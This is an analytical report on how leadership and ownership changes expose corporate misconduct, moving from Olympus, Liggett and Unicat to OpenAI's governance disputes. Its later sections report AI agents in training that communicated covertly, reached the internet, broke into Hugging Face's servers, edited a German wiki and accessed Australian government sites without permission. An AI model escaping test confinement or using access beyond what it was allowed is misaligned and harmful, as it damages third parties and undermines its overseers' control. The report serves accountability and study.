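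Woodford had the top job but did not control the board, much as Chile's first elected president after Pinochet did not control the army. *Big baths around turnovers* notes that studies usually assume a replaced chief executive leaves the company, and examines what changes when the predecessor stays on the board. Olympus is an extreme case, because Woodford's predecessor could both discourage questions and help remove the person asking them.

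Dismissing Woodford didn't keep the misconduct hidden, because he could take the evidence to people the board didn't control. An official who falls out with a dictatorship might have to flee the country first. But Woodford needed the documents, and he probably wouldn't have got them if he hadn't been president. The change of leadership therefore helped expose the misconduct, even though the board dismissed him within six months.

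Punishment was light. In July 2013 a Tokyo court gave Kikukawa and two other former executives suspended prison sentences and fined Olympus 700 million yen, about $7 million. The Serious Fraud Office also charged Olympus and Gyrus, but dropped the case in 2015 after an appeal court ruled that the law it had used did not make it a crime for a company to mislead its own auditors. Woodford had tried to return as president but gave up in January 2012 because Olympus's big Japanese shareholders would not back him.

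### Liggett: a small company that broke ranks

American cigarette makers knew for decades that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, but they denied both in public. Liggett was the smallest of the major companies, with about 2% of the market. The investor Bennett LeBow bought it in 1986.

The new ownership changed nothing for ten years. In April 1994 Liggett's chief executive and six other tobacco executives testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The exposure came instead from a former paralegal, who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents from another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson. The documents reached the press and Congress that spring. State governments began suing the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers.

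In March 1996 Liggett became the first cigarette company to settle smoking-related claims. A year later, in a wider settlement with 22 states, it acknowledged that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors. It also agreed to help the states against the other companies and to hand over its documents, including notes of meetings between the companies' lawyers. The other manufacturers went to court to block the release, arguing that the notes were confidential to all of them and that Liggett could not release them on its own. Liggett had to deliver the disputed papers to courts under seal, and judges spent months deciding which ones the public could see.

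LeBow's motives were largely financial. Liggett was too weak to survive a big defeat in court or to keep paying for lawyers as its larger rivals could. LeBow had also been trying to force a restructuring at a much larger cigarette maker, RJR Nabisco, and hoped a settlement would help. The 1997 agreement required Liggett to pay a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, which was not much for a company with little or no profit. Philip Morris, with about half of the market, would have given up far more by confessing.

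The change of ownership in 1986 mattered mainly because LeBow had fewer ties to the rest of the industry and could decide alone. But it was not enough to bring out the documents. They came out later, when lawsuits made silence expensive and the state attorneys general, who were pursuing civil claims, had something to offer in return.

Liggett's settlement weakened the other tobacco companies' position. In November 1998 the biggest of them agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to put millions of pages of internal documents online. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major manufacturers had conspired to deceive the public, but left Liggett out of the orders because it was unlikely to offend again. The Justice Department investigated whether the executives had lied to Congress in 1994 but charged none of them. A great deal of misconduct was exposed, but the punishment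 was almost entirely financial and fell on the companies.

### Unicat: a buyer finds the evidence

Unicat, a Texas company, sells chemical catalysts for oil refining and steel production. Its co-founder and chief executive, Mani Erfan, arranged 23 illegal sales to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba between about 2014 and 2021. Staff falsified export documents and told colleagues that the business was lawful. When the private equity firm White Deer bought Unicat, the sellers assured the firm in the contract that Unicat had obeyed US sanctions.

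According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of Private Equity Firm Following Voluntary Disclosure* (2025), the pandemic delayed a visit by Unicat's new chief executive until June 2021. During the visit, the chief executive learned that the company had a deal pending with an Iranian customer and cancelled it at once. White Deer hired lawyers, who found a series of earlier sales. White Deer reported the sales to the government about a month after the visit, before its own investigation was complete.

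Erfan pleaded guilty in August 2024 to conspiring to break sanctions and to money laundering, and agreed to pay $1.6 million. In June 2025 the department announced that it would not prosecute White Deer. Unicat avoided prosecution too, under an agreement to give up the proceeds of the illegal sales. It also had to settle with three other authorities, including one over false invoices that had reduced its import duties.

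The agencies counted some of the payments towards one another, so Unicat's total bill was about $5.5 million. The company had received about $3.3 million from the illegal sales and avoided about $1.7 million in duties. It paid only around $560,000 more than it had received or saved, although its true loss was larger because the $3.3 million was revenue, not profit. White Deer also sought reimbursement from the sellers, whose assurance had been false.

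Unicat is the clearest of the four cases in which new management led to exposure. Unlike at FTX, no public crisis had forced the exposure, and unlike Woodford, the new chief executive had the owners' support. The company was also small, and its wrongdoing was easy to recognise. An Iranian name in an order book is a much more obvious sign than, for example, a software test that someone quietly left out of a report.

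### The US policy for buyers

The reward that White Deer received is now a general policy. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, announced it in October 2023 in a speech published as *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Announces New Safe Harbor Policy*. The policy responded to a worry that companies with good compliance programmes would avoid buying companies with a bad history. According to King & Spalding's *Reconsider That Term Sheet*, Monaco warned in the same speech that buyers who skipped proper checks or kept quiet about what they found could still face "full successor liability".

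The detailed rules are in the US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, part of its manual for prosecutors. They create a presumption that prosecutors will not charge a buyer that finds misconduct through its checks shortly before or after the purchase, provided that it:

- reports the misconduct voluntarily, generally within 180 days of completing the purchase;
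- cooperates fully with the investigation;
- fixes the problem, generally within a year of completion;
- pays back any illegal gains and compensates victims where required.

Prosecutors may extend the deadlines, but they expect a buyer to report much sooner than 180 days if the misconduct threatens national security or could cause imminent harm. The purchase must have a genuine business purpose, so a company cannot arrange its own sale to escape accountability. A buyer that misleads prosecutors about what it already knew loses the presumption. If a buyer qualifies, the acquired company's misconduct also will not count as part of the buyer's record in any later case.

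White Deer's case provides little evidence about whether the policy encourages disclosure. The firm reported in 2021, more than two years before Monaco's speech, and may have expected leniency anyway because prosecutors had treated buyers leniently before. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* (2026) gives the example of General Electric, which discovered in connection with its takeover of InVision Technologies that InVision had bribed Chinese officials. General Electric reported the bribery and avoided charges, while InVision had to accept an agreement with prosecutors. White Deer was the first buyer to benefit under the National Security Division's version of the policy, so there are few cases to judge it by.

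In March 2026 the US Department of Justice replaced its divisions' separate policies on corporate crime with a single one. The department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* describes the new policy as covering everything except antitrust. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists the National Security Division's policy among those replaced. The provision for buyers was still in the prosecutors' manual in July 2026.

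### Why a promoted insider has less reason to report

Under the 2026 policy, a company that hasn't changed hands can also avoid prosecution if it reports its misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. So an insider who becomes chief executive could, in principle, get the company much the same deal as a buyer could.

New owners and insiders differ mainly in how a report would affect them. A company must identify everyone responsible, whatever their seniority. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the 2025 policy on which the new rules were modelled, also expected companies to discipline managers who had failed to supervise the offenders. A new owner can name the former chief executive without risk, but an insider who approved or ignored the conduct would have to name themselves.

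Reporting a violation can be in a company's interest but against its chief executive's. Suppose that reporting would cost the company $5 million, and that staying silent would cost it $20 million if the authorities found out. Based on Dyck and colleagues' estimate, the chance of detection might be about one in three. Silence then has an expected cost of about $6.7 million, so the company should report. But suppose the chief executive would be dismissed and prosecuted if the facts came out. Reporting makes that certain, while silence keeps the chance at one in three, so the chief executive has a strong reason to stay quiet.

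Aggravating circumstances, such as serious harm or misconduct that is widespread in the company, widen the gap. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Announces New Safe Harbor for M&A Voluntary Disclosures* notes that in these cases the buyer can still escape prosecution but the acquired company may not. A company that hasn't changed hands has no separate buyer to protect, so an incumbent can expect the least from confessing to the worst misconduct.

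A buyer also runs a new risk by staying silent. If Unicat's new chief executive had let the Iranian sale go ahead, the new management would have committed an offence of its own. An insider who is already implicated adds less to their guilt by letting the misconduct continue. A buyer can also seek compensation from the seller, an option an insider doesn't have.

A company that reports misconduct to the wrong authority can lose much of the reward for disclosing it. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that telling only a regulator or a state government generally doesn't count as voluntary disclosure under the policy, though prosecutors may still give the company some credit. A disclosure also doesn't count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to tell the Justice Department. The policy gives companies no incentive to disclose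 conduct that was dangerous but not criminal, since they don't face charges for it, and this could be a common problem with AI companies.

### Courts outside the company, and liability inside it

In Argentina and Chile, the old rulers controlled or intimidated the courts that might have tried them. None of the four companies had that kind of power. Bankman-Fried's donations to politicians did not stop the prosecution, and the tobacco companies' lobbying could not prevent the states from suing. The courts that eventually punished these companies were already open while the old managers were in charge, but the authorities lacked information and, in Liggett's case, a company willing to break with the others.

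A change of management can help expose corporate misconduct, but misconduct can be punished without one, because a leak, a search warrant or a new auditor can provide the same information. State crimes are often easier to expose than to punish, as they were in Argentina. For companies, exposure tends to be the harder step, although the Olympus and tobacco cases show that it does not always lead to prison.

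New owners also inherit a company's liabilities, whereas new rulers do not inherit criminal guilt. Alfonsín's government could try the junta without becoming a defendant itself, but a company bought through its shares remains the same legal person and stays liable for what it did before. Financier Worldwide explains that a buyer of assets alone usually avoids the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to take them on, the deal is really a merger, the business simply continues under a new name, or the sale was a fraud to escape liability. A contract can make the seller reimburse the buyer, but it cannot stop the government from pursuing the company.

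Inherited liability gives buyers a reason to investigate a company before they buy it, but also a reason to stay silent if they discover misconduct afterward. The leniency policy is meant to remove that reason to stay silent. It resembles an amnesty in that the state gives up a prosecution in return for something it wants. But the amnesties in Argentina and Chile protected the people who had committed the crimes, whereas this policy protects a buyer who did not take part and leaves the former managers open to prosecution. Evidence collected by Unicat's new owners, for example, helped secure Erfan's guilty plea.

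## What have changes of leadership and ownership at AI companies brought to light?

Unicat's buyers controlled the company, had taken no part in its offences and could expect leniency for reporting them. The best-known changes of leadership and ownership at AI companies have lacked at least one of these advantages. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and lost control of the company within days. Elon Musk ran both xAI and SpaceX when they merged. Much of what the public now knows about OpenAI's leadership came from people who had left and from a lawsuit, while the chief executive they criticised was still in office.

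### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its nonprofit board still governed the whole business in 2023. On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and to remove him and his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced the same day that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples and mentioned no safety incident.

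Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) calls the response to the dismissal an employee revolt. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

OpenAI had two interim chief executives that week. The second, Emmett Shear, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and promised a full report from an independent investigator. The company agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, before Shear had time to commission the report.

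Altman's removal as chief executive lasted five days, but three of the four directors who had accused him, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, lost their board seats permanently. The fourth, D'Angelo, kept his seat, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### A review without a published report

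In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

The public got a summary a few paragraphs long. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers and accurately described its reasons in its announcement. But the firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond. It attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers.

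This last finding concerns only why the directors acted, not whether Altman had told them the truth. If a chief executive falsely told a board that a model had passed its safety review, and the board dismissed him for lying, a reviewer could accurately attribute the dismissal to a loss of trust, even though the lie was about safety. OpenAI's summary doesn't say whether any particular statement by Altman was true.

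OODA Loop (2024) reports that OpenAI withheld the full report of the review, but according to Tech Brew, an investigation by *The New Yorker* found that the review never produced a written report. If so, a future management that looked into the review would find interview notes and many documents, but no written conclusions. It could still release the lawyers' notes, since the right to keep them confidential belongs to the company, as it did at FTX.

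Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN* (2024), that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They gave no details either. The reinstatement therefore kept the evidence from the public for the time being, though outsiders could not judge whether any of it concerned dangerous conduct.

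### What people said after leaving

The next disclosures came from departing staff. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, resigned. The team worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

In the same week, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

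Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares. He may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

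The agreements made it very expensive to reveal an incident, though they did not conceal a particular one. They also make it hard to know how much misconduct there was at OpenAI before 2024, because outsiders cannot tell an employee who signed and kept quiet from one who had nothing to report.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on users in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that it had run a small test without the board's review.

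In a podcast that May, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This reasonably answers the suggestion that the release was dangerous, but not the complaint that nobody had told the board.

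### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The trial was about OpenAI's conversion, but Altman's honesty was relevant, and a court can make witnesses answer questions even if they signed exit agreements that forbid them to speak.

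Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the request of other directors, he put it into a 52-page document. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he confirms that the document included screenshots. Most came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He kept the document from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the problem go away.

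Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati accused Altman in her testimony of telling different people opposite things and sometimes deceiving her. Yet she had wanted him to stay in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart without him. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati also testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board.

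According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she had seen OpenAI shift from research towards commercial products. OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, in late 2024, but it did so openly, so the decision isn't hidden conduct.

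These witnesses' accounts are not all independent, because much of Sutskever's document relied on what Murati had given him. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Musk stood to gain from damaging it. But Murati's criticism is more believable because she wanted to keep Altman, and McCauley had no rival company to promote.

"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy, blamed some of the conflict on misunderstandings, and criticised how the board had removed him.

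On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue and that the jury thought he had known about the restructuring plans by 2021.

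Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". OpenAI had also argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and that his donations came with no conditions. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. Fortune (2026) notes that an appeal may be difficult, because when someone learned something is a question of fact, and the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

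Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. If he had won, accountability might have led to a change of leadership, whereas after a dictatorship the change of leadership usually comes first. The trial exposed a good deal while the leaders stayed in their posts, but it punished nobody.

The failed dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI still helped bring information to light. Sutskever wrote his document for directors who were considering the dismissal, and the dispute produced several former insiders who could describe what they had seen. Similarly, Michael Woodford obtained documents during his brief presidency of Olympus and took them with him when he left.

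### Dishonesty is not the same as danger

The disclosures about OpenAI differ a great deal in how well anyone has established them, and only some concern safety.

| Allegation | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled directors and executives | Sutskever, Murati, McCauley and Toner | Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| He wrongly said that a model could skip the safety board | Murati, under oath | The court made no finding |
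| The board was not told before ChatGPT's release | Toner | Taylor and Summers say it used an existing model |
| Leavers had to promise silence or risk their shares | Vox, with documents | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
| Microsoft tested a model in India without the required review | Kokotajlo | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |

The India test is the clearest case of hidden unsafe conduct, because Microsoft has admitted that it skipped a safety check. The admission does not show that the test hurt anyone or that a review would have stopped it. Much more testimony supports the accusations of dishonesty, but a chief executive can mislead a board about matters that endanger nobody.

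Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati's account of the safety board. He alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice makes clear that Schizer was giving an opinion about facts that Molo still had to prove. Murati's testimony supports the allegation that Altman made a false statement, but it does not by itself show that the model was released without a review.

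Directors can dismiss someone they no longer trust without proving anything, but a regulator or prosecutor must point to a specific act and usually to a specific rule it broke. Two and a half years of disclosures about OpenAI produced many reasons for distrust but little evidence of specific violations.

### Nvidia: a resignation that did not last

Nvidia mainly makes chips, and its dispute with the authorities is about export controls, so its case is of limited use here. Investigators have looked into whether restricted Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

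*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Harvey Jones, at first told investors on an earnings call that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and many technology founders were lobbying for Huang's return. On 20 November President Donald Trump said that he would "love to see Jensen be given a second chance" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*). He repeated the call two days later. On 23 November, less than two weeks after the resignation, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and the shares rose by about a third.

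The directors said that input from senior US officials had convinced them Huang posed no security risk. Trump added that, according to the attorney general, officials had no indication that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nobody has publicly shown otherwise, but the attorney general's statement is weaker evidence than a completed investigation would be, because the attorney general serves under a president who had openly asked for Huang's return and the company had not finished its own review of whether it had obeyed the export rules.

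The inquiries continued after Huang resigned and after he returned. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) describes plans by incoming Democratic committee chairs to investigate both Nvidia's sales and the government's part in the board's decision. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that one Republican senator called for subpoenas of the directors. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had created new compliance posts and a board committee on export controls.

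### Why founders are hard to displace

Altman and Huang each had the leverage to return because other people expected to lose money, or something else they valued, if he stayed away. Neither founder relied on a majority of votes. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Huang owned only a few per cent of Nvidia. Both boards could formally have refused to take them back.

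OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft then offered them jobs, which made their threat to leave believable. OpenAI's researchers were its main asset, so it could have done little if nearly all of them had left.

The episode resembles the Argentine army's revolts of 1987, when the government gave in to officers it could not do without. But the officers feared prosecution, whereas hardly any of OpenAI's staff had anything to hide, and many probably thought the dismissal unfair. A founder facing dismissal can therefore keep his job without accomplices if colleagues and investors depend on his success.

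OpenAI's directors also weakened their own position by keeping their plans secret. This stopped Altman from organising against them, but it left them with one vague sentence to show 770 worried employees. Murati, whom they had just put in charge, pressed them for a fuller explanation. If the directors had published some of Sutskever's evidence, the staff might still have revolted, but they would have known what the dispute was about. Woodford, by contrast, went straight to a newspaper, and Olympus soon had to confess.

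OpenAI's board looks unlikely to dismiss Altman again. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, argues that the present directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. Tech Brew, summarising *The New Yorker*, describes the board as filled with Altman's allies. The two descriptions don't quite match, but neither suggests that the directors are eager to revisit his 2023 dismissal.

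Founders sometimes leave for good. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the taxi company Uber in June 2017 because large investors demanded it. That November his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, who came from outside the company, disclosed that hackers had stolen the data of 57 million people a year earlier and that Uber had paid them to keep quiet. A lasting change of leadership at an AI developer might look similar. The main difference is that Uber's investors wanted the founder out, whereas at OpenAI and Nvidia the people with most at stake generally wanted him back.

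### Mergers under the same control

xAI merged with Musk's social network X in 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026. xAI's legal owner changed both times, but Musk controlled the companies before and after.

A merger between companies run by the same person gives nobody a new reason to look for hidden misconduct. White Deer could blame Unicat's former chief executive and seek compensation from the sellers, but if SpaceX found that xAI had hidden a dangerous test, it would expose its own chief executive. The US leniency policy for buyers would probably not help, because it is meant for purchases between independent parties. Minority shareholders and new directors might still ask questions, but they would need Musk's cooperation to learn much.

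The public could see xAI's best-known failures without the merger revealing them. Its chatbot, Grok, had produced antisemitic posts and sexualised images of real people in view of users, and European regulators opened investigations (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026). Users cannot see conduct inside the company, such as a failed test before a release.

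OpenAI also changed its ownership structure in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its nonprofit and Microsoft each held a little over a quarter of the new company. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could go ahead, which gave them bargaining power that regulators seldom have. They obtained promises about safety oversight, but used that power mainly to set rules for the future and did not publish an account of past events.

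### Listing on the stock market

When a company first sells shares to the public, thousands of outsiders become part-owners with a legal right to information. In the United States, the company must describe the important risks in a prospectus. Its directors and the banks selling the shares may have to compensate investors if the prospectus is seriously misleading, so they have a strong reason to question managers about past incidents.

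Vague warnings may not protect a company from lawsuits. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for presenting security failures as only a possibility when it had already discovered one. By the same reasoning, investors could sue an AI developer for warning that its agents "might" escape from a test if some already had.

But a prospectus covers only what matters to investors. It might leave out an escaped agent that cost the company nothing, even if the incident alarmed safety researchers. Managers also decide which incidents the lawyers hear about.

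OpenAI confidentially filed its first documents for a public offering in June 2026, after a funding round had valued it at $852 billion. US rules let a company keep such a draft secret until about two weeks before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The public therefore learned nothing from the filing at the time, although OpenAI's agents were editing the German programming wiki in the same period.

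SpaceX, which by then included xAI, began trading publicly that same month, and Anthropic was preparing its own listing. The three companies have different owners and structures, but at each, the managers who would have to disclose an old incident are largely the ones who were in charge when it happened.

An official inquiry followed OpenAI's IPO filing within days. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, and that New York had demanded records on advertising, health data, its treatment of children and internal policies. The timing may be a coincidence, because complaints about harm to ChatGPT users were already building up and Florida had already sued. Still, a company about to sell shares has more to lose from a public fight with regulators, which may make it more willing to cooperate.

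A stock market listing could eventually make a founder harder to remove. A private company's board can dismiss the chief executive without watching the share price fall by the minute. Nvidia was listed, so its directors did not have that freedom, and the investors who had lost money that week were among those with the strongest legal claim to know what had gone wrong.

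## How did undisclosed AI incidents come out in 2026, and who can compel answers?

By early October 2026, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had been on the German wiki, broken into Hugging Face and accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The information came from Hugging Face, two people searching the web, a prime minister and OpenAI's own review of its records. Sam Altman was still chief executive, and no new owner had opened the company's files.

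### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed that agents in training were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which they were supposed to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage, and testing resumed after the security team made repairs.

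The agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on.

OpenAI's investigation began three days later, after an alert about agents inside its systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its investigators made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face could reveal the attack but needed OpenAI to identify the attacker, so if OpenAI had kept quiet, people might still be blaming an unknown criminal group.

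The one-day delay was too short for the break-in itself to count as hidden unsafe conduct. It is harder to say whether OpenAI hid the warning signs. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. If any employee's knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI knew about a dangerous problem for well over a month before the break-in, but if only its leaders' knowledge counts, this was probably negligence rather than concealment.

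OpenAI took longer to explain what had happened. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out on 26 August. Two outside organisations, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (which studies AI safety), published their own findings the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

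The technical report included much that Hugging Face's first announcement had left out. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed a customer's systems at another company and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. But it chose which outsiders could check its account, and it gave METR and Redwood six days to do so.

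### The German wiki

OpenAI was much less open about the wiki. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and fellow researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August. They shared their report with Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. The wiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June but may not have known who was behind them.

The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Both are weak evidence, because anyone can choose a name and the cloud service has many customers. The researchers also saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Separately, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's.

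The sources disagree about how long OpenAI had known. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says the company reportedly knew for months. Disclosure could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if officials learned of the incident in August, but if they learned in June, a public warning might have prompted more people to look for OpenAI's agents before the break-in.

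On either account, the wiki is the clearest case of hidden unsafe conduct among the 2026 incidents. OpenAI replied that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that break-in. This may explain why the August report left it out, but not why the company didn't disclose it separately.

Four people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into similar activity more widely, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the company's internal messages.

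Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who, once they knew what to look for, kept finding other sites where agents had gathered. They didn't need access to OpenAI's records because the agents had written on public pages.

### Australia and the notices to other organisations

In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies without permission, including a service that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August, but the company notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The first notice went out about four weeks after the discovery and six days after the wiki story. The story may have led OpenAI to notify the agencies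 sooner, though the timing could be a coincidence.

The public learned from the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had breached government websites. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports his complaint that officials had learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. It maintains that its models did not reach anyone's individual patient, medical or crime records. A few days later, it disclosed a breach of another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

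By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. It sends a notice if a model got past an organisation's security controls without permission or disrupted its services, and says it also does so in doubtful cases. A notice does not necessarily mean that private information leaked. Some cases are fairly minor, such as agents posting messages on other people's websites.

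To find these cases, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, which costs more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrow the results before people review them. After a month, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, but it expected to send more notices. No regulator could easily have done this search from outside, but OpenAI still decides what to search for and which cases are serious enough to report.

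### Reviews at other developers

The Hugging Face break-in led other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic first disclosed three intrusions and had reported a fourth by 9 September, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the weeks after the break-in, Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

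This resembles the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after Enron. Once one incident was exposed, everyone had a reason to look for others. Confessing also became less risky, since a company that admits to the same failure as its biggest rival attracts less blame than the first to admit it. The reviews at Anthropic, Meta and Google took place under the managers who had been in charge when the intrusions happened.

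### Who brought the incidents to light?

The disclosures about OpenAI came from four kinds of source, and the delays varied widely.

| What came out | Source | Date in 2026 | How long OpenAI had known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Victim | 16 July | It did not yet know |
| OpenAI's role in the break-in | Company review | 21 July | One day |
| Warning signs from May and June | Company review | August | Up to three months |
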